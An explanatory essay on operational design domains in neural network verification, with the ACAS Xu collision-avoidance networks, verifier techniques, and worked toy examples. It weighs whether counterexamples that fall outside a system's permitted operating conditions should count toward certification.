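# Operational Design Domains in Neural Network Verification: Which Counterexamples Count

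## What an operational design domain is and what a verifier asks

An operational design domain (ODD) is the documented set of conditions for which engineers designed an automated system or one of its components. For example, the ODD of a driverless shuttle might be one district of a city, in daylight, at low speed. Neural network verification produces mathematical proofs about trained networks. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. If the property fails for any of them, the verifier can return an input that breaks it, called a counterexample.

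Operational design domains become relevant to verification when a developer wants to submit such a proof to a certification authority. The proof covers only the inputs in the stated set, so its value for safety depends on how closely that set matches the conditions in which the system may operate. The match is never exact. Some counterexamples are inputs that could not occur in permitted operation, and engineers disagree about how much these matter.

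### From roads to aircraft

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from driving automation. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, repeats the definition in J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. It defines an ODD as the set of operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". The conditions can concern weather, geography, time of day, or traffic and road features that must be present or absent. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only inside a defined area, in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour.

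An ODD belongs to a feature, so one car can have several ODDs. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) describes a traffic-jam feature that does all the driving in dense traffic on a closed-access freeway and needs a human again once the traffic clears. A parking feature in the same car would have a different ODD. Developers set these limits to make the safety argument finite. According to guidance from the University of York, they should show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Developers who cannot show enough may have to restrict the domain until their evidence covers it.

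ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), numbered ISO 34503, defines a format for ODDs. It sorts conditions into scenery (lanes, junctions and other fixed things), environmental conditions (weather, light, connectivity) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). Boundaries have to be objective, so if a vehicle copes only with light rain, its ODD should define light rain with a number, such as less than 2.5 millimetres per hour. Conditions can also depend on one another. For example, a vehicle might have a limit of 70 kilometres per hour in dry weather and 40 in rain. ISO concedes that no practical ODD will cover everything that occurs where the vehicle is deployed.

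The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted the idea for aviation in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning and split it in two. The operational domain (OD) covers the operating conditions of the whole system. The ODD refines the OD for what EASA calls the AI/ML constituent, meaning the learned model together with the processing immediately before and after it. EASA separates the two because the detail that engineers normally record for a whole aircraft system is too coarse for choosing training data or designing a model. The ODD therefore lists parameters, the range and distribution of each, and any dependencies between them.

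This leaves the vocabulary inconsistent. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the car industry's ODD corresponds to EASA's OD. ISO uses "operational domain" for any set of operating conditions, real or synthetic. For verification, the narrower aviation sense of ODD matters most, because a verifier analyses the learned component.

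An ODD differs from its OD in content as well as level of detail. EASA expects new parameters to appear, such as the brightness and contrast of a camera or the blur that vibration causes. Ranges may be narrower than in the OD or, in exceptional cases, wider if training on a broader range improves the model. Werner and colleagues derived an ODD from the OD for PYCASX, an aircraft collision-avoidance system written in Python. The OD includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet. The network that recommends climbs and descents uses only the height difference between two aircraft, so the ODD replaces absolute altitude with a relative altitude of −10,000 to 10,000 feet. This bound follows from other entries in the tables. Neither aircraft climbs or descends faster than 5,000 feet per minute and the system looks 60 seconds ahead, so two aircraft converging vertically can close at most 10,000 feet.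 The ODD also sets the pilot's reaction time to zero and assumes no GPS error, and any proof over this domain would depend on those simplifications.

EASA also has names for data the system was not designed to handle. An outlier lies outside the range of at least one ODD parameter. An infeasible corner case is a combination of conditions outside the intended function, and hence outside the ODD. A novelty passes every check in the written ODD but would have failed if the ODD had contained one more parameter. For example, if an ODD lists rain and light level but omits smoke, a picture taken through smoke counts as inside the ODD, even though nobody designed the system for it.

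### From a described scene to a list of numbers

Conditions written for people don't translate directly into conditions on a network's inputs. Consider a camera system that guides an aircraft along a runway, with an ODD that includes the words "daylight, dry runway". A pilot can check both by looking out of the window. Suppose the system's network takes greyscale pictures of 256 by 128 pixels. Each picture is an array of 32,768 whole numbers between 0 (black) and 255 (white), and no single entry holds the time of day or the state of the tarmac. Dryness is a pattern across thousands of entries. Nobody has a formula that separates the arrays a camera could record over a dry runway at noon from all the others.

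Requiring every pixel to lie between 0 and 255 is easy, but the resulting set has roughly 10<sup>78,913</sup> members, nearly all of which look like television static. Werner and colleagues note that weather enters an image only indirectly, and EASA expects that some parameters in computer vision will need "a semantic approach", or a definition by meaning. A verifier cannot use such a definition until someone translates it into constraints on the array.

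### The query

A verification query has three parts: a network $N$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$. The verifier tries to prove

$$\text{for all } x \in X:\quad N(x) \in Y.$$

*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) calls the condition on the input the precondition and the condition on the output the postcondition. The verified set, $X$, stands in for the true domain, which is the set of inputs that the network can receive in permitted operation. Nobody knows the true domain exactly.

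The most common query is about robustness. $X$ contains every picture in which no pixel differs from a given photograph by more than a small amount $\epsilon$, and $Y$ contains the outputs in which the correct label has the highest score. A proof shows that the network labels every picture in $X$ correctly, but $X$ includes only pictures close to one photograph, which are a tiny part of any ODD.

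In practice, the verifier searches for a counterexample, an $x$ in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$. If it finds one, the property fails, and solvers report SAT, short for "satisfiable". If it shows that none exists, the property is proved, and solvers report UNSAT, for "unsatisfiable". The verifier may also stop without an answer, because it ran out of time or because its estimate of the output was too rough.

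Neither an undecided query nor an unsuccessful attack is evidence of a fault or of safety. Programs that search for counterexamples by trial can show that a property fails, but as Brix and colleagues stress, failing to find one does not imply that the property holds.

Counterexamples are much easier to check than proofs, since anyone can run the input through the network and look at the output. VNN-COMP, the annual verifier competition that Brix and colleagues describe, came to rely on such checks. In 2021 the organisers settled contradictory results by majority vote. From 2022, a tool that reported a counterexample had to produce it. The tool lost 100 points if it could not, while a correct answer earned 10.

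### ACAS Xu

Much of the debate about domains uses the ACAS Xu neural networks as its example. Large commercial aircraft must carry a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision. ACAS X is a newer design for that system, and ACAS Xu is its variant for unmanned aircraft, which recommends turns. The developers of ACAS Xu first used a lookup table that maps sensor measurements to recommendations. The table needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a concern on certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to replace it.

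*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied an early prototype of those networks. The prototype consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous recommendation and a value for the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Together they take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the same five numbers, which describe the encounter as seen from above. The ranges below come from *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example by MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB.

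| Input | Meaning | Unit | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance from own aircraft to the intruder | feet | 0 to 60,760 |
| θ | Angle to the intruder, relative to own heading | radians | −π to π |
| ψ | Intruder's heading, relative to own heading | radians | −π to π |
| v<sub>own</sub> | Own speed | feet per second | 100 to 1,200 |
| v<sub>int</sub> | Intruder's speed | feet per second | 0 to 1,200 |

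A set like this, with a lower and an upper bound for each input and no constraints between inputs, is called a box. The largest distance in this one is ten nautical miles.

The network outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (keep the present course), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3 degrees per second.

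Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argue that this is not enough for a network, which accepts a continuum of inputs and could misbehave between any two tested points. One of the properties they wrote is that the network never recommends "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead. The verified set for that query is the small part of the box where the intruder is directly ahead. So the verified set usually reflects the choice of both the domain in which the system operates and the situation that the property is about.

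This case is easier than the runway pictures because it has few inputs, and each has a unit and a physical meaning that an engineer can debate.

### How verifiers reach an answer

Most of these networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) as their activation function. A ReLU returns its input if that is positive (the unit is active) and zero otherwise (the unit is inactive). Everything else in such a network is addition and multiplication by fixed weights, so the ReLUs are what make verification difficult.

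The cheapest way to deal with them is bound propagation. It starts from the range of each input and works out, layer by layer, a range that each later value cannot leave. Take a toy network with one input $x$ and two hidden units,

$$N(x) = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x),$$

and let the verified set be all $x$ from −1 to 1. The property is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Over this set each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so bound propagation returns an output range of 0 to 2. That is too wide to prove the property. Yet the property is true, because the two units are never positive together and the real output never exceeds 1. The method lost track of the connection between them. Its ranges are safe to rely on, since the true output always lies inside, but they can be too loose to be useful, and then the answer is "undecided".

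Cutting the set in half fixes this. For $x$ from 0 to 1, the second unit is always zero, so the output range shrinks to between 0 and 1 and the property follows. The other half works the same way, so the property is proven for the whole set. MathWorks applies this method to ACAS Xu. It cuts each of the five input ranges into 12 slices, which makes 12<sup>5</sup>, or 248,832, small boxes, and labels each one verified, violated or unproven. Finer slices leave less of the domain unproven but require much more computation. With 24 slices per input, there would be almost eight million boxes.

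A complete solver always reaches a proof or a counterexample, given unlimited time. This is possible because each ReLU has only two states, and once every unit's state is fixed, the whole network is linear and linear programming can answer the query. The naive procedure tries every combination of states, which makes $2^n$ cases for $n$ units. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there are about 10<sup>90</sup> cases. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

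The Reluplex solver delays splitting ReLUs for as long as it can. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables whose values can temporarily violate the ReLU function. It repairs these violations one at a time, looking for values that satisfy all the constraints together. It splits a unit into an active and an inactive case only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the bounds on every variable as it goes, and a bound that excludes zero determines a unit's state without a split. On ACAS Xu, splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the states of the rest.

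Even so, the solver ran out of time on some queries, so a complete method can also return "undecided". A "proved" result could also be wrong, because Reluplex computes with rounded numbers for speed. Its developers added checks on the accumulated error but state that these do not guarantee soundness.

Researchers still build on the method, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks, the kind that process images. The strongest tools, however, have combined the two approaches using branch and bound, which computes bounds, splits the problem where the bounds are too loose, and repeats. The top three teams at VNN-COMP 2022 all used this method and ran their tools on graphics processors. The test networks that year had up to 140 million parameters.

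### The set comes from outside

The toy network also shows that the verifier's answer depends on $X$. If we change the property to "the output never exceeds 0.8", it fails over the inputs from −1 to 1, with $x = 0.9$ as a counterexample, but holds over the inputs from −0.5 to 0.5. The two queries differ only in $X$, and both answers are correct.

Something similar can happen with real domains. MathWorks calls its five ranges the ODD, "the space of all valid inputs". Werner and colleagues reproduce a different ODD for ACAS Xu from MLEAP, a European research project on the approval of machine learning in aviation. In MLEAP's ODD, the distance to the intruder ranges from 499 to 185,318 feet, and the aircraft's own speed starts at 50 instead of MathWorks' 100. The caption gives the speeds in feet per minute, which is almost certainly a slip for feet per second, since 1,200 feet per minute is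 about 12 knots. Werner and colleagues object that MLEAP's ODD doesn't specify the type of aircraft, so it would include helicopters.

A proof over the MathWorks box does not cover an intruder 100,000 feet away, and a proof over MLEAP's ranges does not cover one at 300 feet. A verifier will accept either set as input. It cannot check whether the set matches the true domain, because the query does not include that domain.

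## The case for discarding counterexamples outside the domain

A verifier searches the whole verified set, including any part outside the true domain, so it may return a counterexample that no permitted operation could produce. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, a talk at the 2026 High Confidence Software and Systems conference, Cong Liu says that such counterexamples "are not meaningful for certification".

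Liu, a principal engineer at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, writes that engineers commonly build the verified set from the range of values each input takes in the training data. This produces a box, which treats the inputs as independent. But sensors on an aircraft measure the same physical surroundings, so their readings are often correlated, and many combinations in the box never occur. Liu calls the box "overly conservative" because a network that behaves well in every real flight can still fail verification over it, and proposes using a convex hull instead.

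In their joint *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and Collins found that formal methods can help to assess a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of EASA's certification objectives. A developer would submit a proof as evidence that the network meets an objective, and a counterexample would be evidence that it does not. In Liu's view, a counterexample from outside the ODD is not evidence either way.

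Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, use the term "data manifold" for the inputs a network will encounter in operation, which are usually a small part of all possible inputs. They see "no reason to require any particular behaviour from the network" off the manifold, so they want specifications to cover only the inputs on it. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, complain that counterexamples are often out of distribution and hence "of little value", especially for global properties, which must hold for every input the network accepts.

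Software testers have the same problem. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, examined three programs that generate test inputs for networks and found that, on average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid. Developers have to spend time working out whether the input in each failed test makes sense, and Dola and colleagues worry that they will stop using the tools. Invalid tests can also make testing look more thorough than it is. In one case, valid tests activated 69% of a small network's neurons, and adding invalid tests raised the figure to 81%.

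In these numbers, "invalid" means "unlike the training data", which doesn't establish that an input is outside the ODD. Dola and colleagues used a second network to estimate how likely each input was, given the training data, and counted inputs below a threshold as invalid.

### A requirement with a condition

The argument for Liu's position is short. A safety requirement for a learned component applies in permitted operation. If $D$ is the true domain, $N$ the network and $Y$ the set of acceptable outputs, the requirement is

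$$\text{for all } x:\quad \text{if } x \in D, \text{ then } N(x) \in Y.$$

The requirement is an if-then statement, so an input refutes it only when the condition holds and the conclusion fails. An input outside $D$ does not meet the condition, so it cannot refute the requirement, whatever the network outputs.

Suppose a small drone with a top speed of 150 feet per second carries an ACAS Xu network. The MathWorks box allows speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. A dangerous advisory for an own speed of 800 feet per second would break no requirement about this drone, which cannot go that fast in any wind, but it would count as a counterexample if the network were on a jet.

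Discarding out-of-domain counterexamples fits the formal definition of a counterexample. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) defines counterexamples relative to the property's input set. If we replace that set with the true domain, inputs outside the domain are no longer counterexamples.

VNN-COMP, the verifier competition, now rejects counterexamples that fall outside the input domain even by a rounding error. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints, as long as the violation was within a small tolerance. But a tolerance on the inputs enlarges the verified set, and a property that holds over the original set may fail over the larger one. In the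 toy network from the previous section, the output never exceeds 1 for inputs from −1 to 1, yet an input of 1.00001 gives an output of 1.00001. With a tolerance that allowed this input, one tool could prove the property, another could return the input as a counterexample, and the organisers would have to accept both answers.

In 2026 a counterexample's input had to satisfy the constraints exactly. The organisers gave full points if the output missed its constraint by up to 0.0001, because programs round differently when they run a network, but a tool could not use such a borderline result to overturn another tool's proof.

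Liu's argument applies only to inputs outside the ODD, not to every input that nobody has seen yet. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) illustrates the difference. Lateral spreading is the sideways movement of ground in an earthquake. A solver found an input for which one model broke a rule about distance. At 2.501 kilometres and a peak ground acceleration of 0.33 g, the model predicted a 54% probability of spreading, although the data from Christchurch, New Zealand, contain no spreading in that region. Such a site could exist, and the counterexample revealed that the model had few examples to learn from there.

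Engineers at Collins treat this kind of gap as their responsibility. Darren Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, uses "generalization" for a network's response to new inputs in the ODD that fall between the training points, and says developers have to verify it. Cofer also describes an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network in which the aircraft failed to turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance. Cofer classed this as unintended behaviour. Arthur Clavière (2025), in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, presents a method in which Collins engineers divide a bounded input space into regions and try to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold in each. Where the proof fails, they sample or generate more data and divide the region further.

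The argument also depends on why an input lies outside the true domain. Physics may rule it out, or the ODD may forbid the conditions that cause it, but forbidden conditions can still happen. Conventional software typically checks for invalid input and returns an error, but as Dola and colleagues point out, networks rarely have such a check or any output that means "error". A collision-avoidance network will turn any five numbers into an advisory. So if the developer discards a counterexample because the ODD forbids it, some other part of the system has to enforce the ODD.

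### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

What the verifier's answer implies for the requirement depends on how the verified set $X$ relates to $D$.

| Relation | A proof over $X$ | A counterexample in $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ contains $D$ | holds for all of $D$ | may lie outside $D$ |
| $X$ lies inside $D$ | leaves the rest of $D$ unverified | refutes the requirement |
| $X$ and $D$ overlap, and neither contains the other | holds only for the overlap | may lie outside $D$ |

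The table follows from the meaning of "for all". If $X$ contains $D$, a property proved for every member of $X$ also holds for every member of $D$, but a counterexample in $X$ may lie outside $D$. If $X$ lies inside $D$, every counterexample in $X$ is also in $D$, but a proof over $X$ does not cover the rest of $D$.

A set that is too narrow is a more serious error than one that is too wide, because it produces proofs that look complete but don't cover all of $D$, whereas false alarms from a wide set only waste time. A developer who cannot match $D$ exactly could use a wide set for proofs and a narrow one for finding faults. Inputs recorded during permitted operation are good candidates for the narrow set, since a violation on an accurate recording is beyond dispute.

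Engineers sometimes make the input set too wide on purpose. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an input that means "yes" or "no", which the network receives as 0 or 1. A verifier can treat the two values as separate cases, but each extra case greatly increases the computation needed, so engineers usually allow everything from 0 to 1. A proof over the whole interval covers both possible values, but a counterexample at 0.97 is no use because the input can only be 0 or 1.

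A box based on training data will often overlap with $D$ without containing it. The box is too wide because it includes combinations of input values that never occur, and too narrow if an input in service ever goes beyond its range in training. To rely on a proof over the box, the developer must also verify the part of $D$ outside it or show that there is no such part. The developer must also show that a counterexample belongs to $D$ before relying on it.

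Engineers often call an out-of-domain counterexample "spurious", but the word has another meaning in neural network verification. Some tools verify a simplified network whose outputs are always at least as high as those of the real one. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) calls a counterexample spurious if it breaks the property on the simplified network but not on the real one. Engineers can detect this kind by running the input through the real network. They can't detect an out-of-domain counterexample this way, because the real network does produce the bad output, and running it doesn't show whether the input could ever occur in operation.

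### Empty and tiny sets

The narrowest possible $X$ is the empty set, for which "for all $x$ in $X$, $N(x)$ is in $Y$" is vacuously true for any network and any $Y$. A property can pass merely because its condition never holds, a problem that *Bounded Loops* (2026) credits Beer and colleagues with identifying in formal verification in 2001. *LASA* (2025) gives the example of the rule "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which is true of any system in which nobody sends a request.

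Each constraint added to remove out-of-domain counterexamples can contradict another constraint and leave no inputs to verify. Suppose one engineer knows that two sensor readings never differ by more than 0.2 and adds that to the query. Another engineer wants to examine cases of strong disagreement and adds that the readings differ by at least 0.5. No input satisfies both constraints, so the verifier finds no counterexample and reports a proof.

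Such mistakes are easy to miss. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), a paper on automatically translating mathematics into machine-checkable form, reports one in a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. A check that translated the formal statement back into ordinary mathematics rated it faithful to the original, but a review of the proof then found that two of the assumptions contradicted each other. The project now replaces each theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the assumptions are probably contradictory.

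The engineer can run a similar check on a network by asking the verifier to prove something impossible, such as that the output is both above 1 and below 0. If the verifier reports a proof, no input satisfies the constraints. An even easier check is to confirm that an input recorded in service satisfies every constraint.

A tiny set passes these checks because it isn't empty. A square with sides of 0.01 covers one ten-thousandth of the unit square, and a proof over it is correct but nearly worthless. Anyone who discards counterexamples can be tempted to shrink the set until none remain, so each cut needs a justification that doesn't depend on the counterexample it removes.

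### Two sensors that agree

Consider two redundant sensors that measure the same quantity. Their readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each lie between 0 and 1, and in service they differ by at most 0.2. The network is a single ReLU,

$$N(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2 - 0.3),$$

and the requirement is that the output never exceeds 0.1.

The engineer starts with the box, in which each reading can take any value from 0 to 1. The output is highest at the corner (1, 0), where $x_1$ is as large as possible and $x_2$ is as small as possible. It reaches 0.7 there, so the verifier reports a violation.

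That verdict doesn't show how much of the box is in violation. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, raise this as a general weakness of yes-or-no answers. Their own toy network also fails at (1, 0), and they develop a method to map the safe regions instead. Our example is simple enough to map by hand. The output exceeds 0.1 wherever $x_1 - x_2$ exceeds 0.4, so every violation requires the sensors to disagree by more than 0.4. The violations fill a triangle with two sides of 0.6 and an area of 0.18, or 18% of the box.

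The sensors never disagree that much in service, so the engineer adds the constraint that they differ by at most 0.2. This leaves a diagonal band that covers 36% of the box, since the two triangles outside it have legs of 0.8 and together cover 0.8², or 64%. Inside the band, $x_1 - x_2 - 0.3$ is at most −0.1, so the output is always 0 and the verifier proves the requirement.

If the 0.2 is right, Liu's position is sensible here, because the network is safe wherever it will operate and a certification authority has no reason to reject it over (1, 0).

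But the safety argument now depends on that 0.2. Suppose it came from tests in a warm hangar, but the readings can differ by 0.45 in cold weather, which the ODD permits. Then $x_1 = 0.7$ and $x_2 = 0.25$ is a possible input, the output is 0.15, and the requirement fails. The earlier proof was correct but didn't cover this case. The engineer had replaced an input set that was too wide with one that was too narrow, and the verifier could not have detected the mistake.

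### What to do with an impossible counterexample

Before discarding a counterexample that looks impossible, the engineer has to show that it is. The evidence should come from outside the network, for example from physics, a sensor's specification or the way the inputs are defined. Suppose a network receives an aircraft's distance from the starting point of a straight route and its distance from the route itself. The starting point is on the route, so the distance to the route can never be the larger of the two. The engineer can therefore rule out any counterexample in which it is larger, without any flight data. If the engineer can't find an argument of this kind, the counterexample should stand. An input's absence from the data isn't enough to show that it is impossible, as the Christchurch model illustrates.

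The next step is to tighten the verified set with a rule that excludes the whole class of impossible inputs, not just a single point. If the engineer in the sensor example removed only (1, 0), the verifier could still return (0.99, 0.01), where the output is 0.68. Requiring the readings to differ by at most 0.2 removes all such points. The rule should also agree with the records. If even one accurate recording from permitted operation breaks it, the rule is wrong and the new set is too narrow.

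Then the engineer has to run the verifier again. This step is easy to skip because the counterexample already has an explanation, but a verifier usually returns only one counterexample, and others may exist. Boetius and colleagues distinguish early-exit verifiers, which stop at the first counterexample they find, from optimal verifiers, which return the one that violates the property most. Neither kind selects for inputs that can occur. In the cold-weather version of the sensor example, an optimal verifier working on the box would return (1, 0), which is still impossible. An engineer who dismissed it and stopped there would miss the real violation at (0.7, 0.25). A second run with the correct limit of 0.45 in the query would find a real violation.

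### Why not just retrain?

It might seem easier to skip all this and train the network to behave well on the counterexample too. Then nobody would have to argue about whether the input is possible. Boetius and colleagues study this kind of repair, which alternates between finding counterexamples and changing the network to remove them. They express the goal as an optimisation problem:

$$\text{minimise } J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad N_\theta(x) \in Y \text{ for all } x \in X.$$

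Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $J$ measures how badly the network performs, for example by its error on the training data. Every input in $X$ adds a constraint. If $X$ is wider than $D$, the extra constraints can only rule out weights that would otherwise be allowed, so the best achievable $J$ stays the same or gets worse.

Repairing a counterexample outside the domain can make a model worse inside it. Suppose a model with a single weight $a$ outputs $ax$, and its job is to reproduce inputs from 0 to 1. The output must never exceed 1. Setting $a = 1$ does the job perfectly and meets the requirement over this domain. But if the verified set mistakenly runs from 0 to 2, the verifier returns $x = 2$, an input that never occurs, because the output there is 2. To repair this, $a$ has to drop to 0.5, and the model then returns 0.5 for an input of 1, which does occur.

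A bigger model can avoid the damage. With one extra ReLU, it can compute $x - \max(0, x - 1)$, which equals the input up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. But the extra ReLU outputs 0 for every input from 0 to 1, so it takes up capacity that the network could have used for its actual task. This matters less when the network has more capacity to spare, and in a large network the loss may be negligible.

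Repair also takes time, because each round requires a new verification, and an input set that is too wide gives the verifier more places to find violations. Boetius and colleagues prove that repair of ReLU networks may never end if the input set is unbounded. They could not settle whether it always ends for bounded sets such as boxes.

Retraining is a better use of effort when the engineer has tried and failed to show that the input is impossible. In the sensor example, the engineer would retrain on (0.7, 0.25) but not on (1, 0).

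## The case for taking those counterexamples seriously

The engineer in the sensor example discarded the counterexample (1, 0) because two working sensors never disagree that much. But if the second sensor breaks and reads 0 while the first reads 1, the network receives that input and outputs 0.7, which is above the limit of 0.1. An input that cannot occur in permitted operation may therefore still reach the network when a component fails.

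Faulty sensors and deliberate attacks are both reasons to take out-of-domain counterexamples seriously. Critics can also argue that the human description of a domain is a poor guide to the network's behaviour, that systems leave their domains, and that developers can choose a domain to suit the proof. Someone who agrees with Liu can reply to all of these arguments that such inputs matter but belong to a separate requirement with its own verified set.

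### The human description and the network

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper from the 2024 SAFECOMP conference on computer safety, Ryan and McDermid argue that engineers rely too much on a human description of the domain. Such a description works for ordinary hardware. For example, engineers build a component for a certain temperature range, a simple sensor shows when the temperature leaves it, and the operator understands the surroundings much as the designers did. An ODD for a driverless car also describes the domain in human terms, such as roads, signs and weather, but the car's network processes arrays of numbers. Ryan and McDermid expect engineers who plan their tests around the human description to miss failures and gain "false confidence". In their view, a tighter description or more training data would only "plug a few more holes".

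Suppose the ODD of the runway camera ends at sunset. A picture taken ten minutes after sunset is outside the domain, but its pixel values may be very similar to those of a picture taken ten minutes before sunset, which is inside. If the network misses the edge of the runway in the later picture, it may well miss it in the earlier one too, so an engineer who discards the later picture loses a warning about a possible failure inside the domain.

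Liu could answer that if the failure extends into the domain, the verifier will find a counterexample there too. That answer works for ACAS Xu, whose inputs are five numbers with units, but not for the camera, because nobody can write down the set of daylight pictures for the verifier to search.

The two examples in the position paper are reasons to search harder inside the domain, but they don't show that failures outside it matter. In one, the image-recognition program YOLO v5 labelled street art on a building as a bus. The other is the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, where the automated car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, lost information about the pedestrian's path and did not warn the distracted safety driver. Murals and people with bicycles are ordinary sights in a city, so a human description of city driving would include both.

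Ryan and McDermid propose "interrogating" the trained network to map where it actually works. Developers would compare this map with the human description and look for a system-level safeguard for each gap. They would retrain only if a gap was dangerous and no safeguard dealt with it better. Retraining can change where the network works, so they might have to redo the safety analysis. Out-of-domain counterexamples would help build the map. But someone would have to translate it into terms that a safety engineer can use, and Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible the approach is.

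*False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how often an unlikely input reveals a real mistake. The researchers let a verifier change each pixel of a picture by up to 3% of the brightness range. For one network that reads handwritten digits, the verifier found counterexamples for 695 of 993 pictures. The researchers then checked by eye whether the network's new answer was defensible, for instance because a sloppy 0 also looked like a 6. They counted 79 defensible answers, or about 11%, although the paper gives the rate as 12.86%. For a network that classifies small photographs, the figure was 35 of 615, or about 6%.

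Most of the counterexamples were plain errors on pictures that a person could read. A strict reading of an ODD might still exclude most of the counterexamples, because no camera is likely to produce the exact pixel changes that a verifier picks. The study is only weak evidence for aircraft because it is about disputed labels, not ODDs.

### Outside the boundary

Weather changes mid-flight and operators make mistakes, so systems sometimes end up outside their domains. Developers of conventional avionics software have to plan for this. The standard for such software, DO-178C, has five levels, from A (most critical) to E (no effect on safety). According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, developers at Level C and above have to test with abnormal inputs and conditions and show that the software does nothing it shouldn't. NASA lists out-of-range data values among the causes of "off-nominal"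 behaviour in spacecraft, and notes a common belief that developers neither identify nor test enough of the critical cases.

Cofer applies the same idea to networks in the 2023 talk, defining robustness as how a system responds to inputs near the boundary of the ODD and comparing those inputs to the abnormal inputs in DO-178C. Cofer and Liu may disagree, but they both work at Collins and have verified a collision-avoidance network together.

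EASA also asks developers to verify robustness in adverse conditions, with test cases that include out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs. This is hard to reconcile with a blanket rule that nothing outside the ODD is meaningful for certification. However, EASA defines "out of distribution" relative to the training data, so some of these inputs may lie inside the ODD. In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA asks for evidence, including robustness testing, that a system works safely within its declared operational domain.

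Searching outside the domain can also show how much room for error there is. In the sensor example, the readings differ by at most 0.2 in service. If the engineer raises this limit in the query and runs the verifier again, the proof still holds at 0.3 and at 0.4, where the output just reaches its limit of 0.1, but fails at anything higher. So the network tolerates twice the disagreement that the engineer measured, but not the 0.45 that occurs in cold weather. The engineer would then know that safety depends on the difference staying no higher than 0.4, and could check that in the cold. The most useful counterexample here is one close to the domain, such as (0.7, 0.29), because the worst one, (1, 0), shows little about the margin.

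Avionics practice supports the reply as well as the argument. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), engineers sometimes misread the older standard, DO-178B, to mean that robustness tests are additional to tests based on requirements. DO-178C clarifies that every test, including those with abnormal inputs, should be based on a requirement. So someone has to specify the correct response to an abnormal input before a test with that input can fail.

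The correct response to abnormal conditions may be modest. *Verification of Robustness for FPGAs and CEH to Meet Compliance to Objectives* (2015), which deals with programmable chips and other airborne electronics, accepts that a device sometimes need not work normally under abnormal conditions, as long as it returns to normal when the conditions do. An ordinary feedforward network automatically meets that standard because its outputs depend only on the current input. But the aircraft may not recover so easily if the network has already steered it towards a hill. The requirement therefore has to cover what the network does during the abnormal period, which is the behaviour an out-of-domain counterexample shows.

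### Broken sensors and attackers

Some sensor failures arguably belong inside the domain already. EASA's definition of the OD refers to foreseeable conditions, which include non-normal and emergency operation. If an aircraft has to survive the loss of one sensor, its designers should expect readings from a broken sensor, and a domain that excludes those readings is too narrow.

A simple safeguard would compare the two readings and ignore the network's output whenever they differ by more than 0.2. The system would then never act on the network's output at (1, 0). The proof would cover every pair of readings that passed the check, whether the readings came from working sensors, broken ones or an attacker.

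But readings can pass the check and still be false. Suppose ice blocks both sensors, and both read 0.2 when the true value is 0.9. The pair is in the verified set and the network's response to it meets the requirement, but that response is wrong for the true value. The verifier could not have found this problem with any choice of domain, because the query contains the readings but not the true value.

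Excluding inputs because they are improbable is harder to justify when the system could be attacked. An engineer might leave out a combination of readings that should occur once in a billion flights, but someone who can alter the data on its way to the network can produce it at will. An attacker may even be able to produce geometrically impossible inputs. If the navigation software calculates an aircraft's distance to a route and its distance to the route's starting point from the same position, the distance to the route can never exceed the distance to the starting point. An attacker who changes the numbers after that calculation can violate this constraint.

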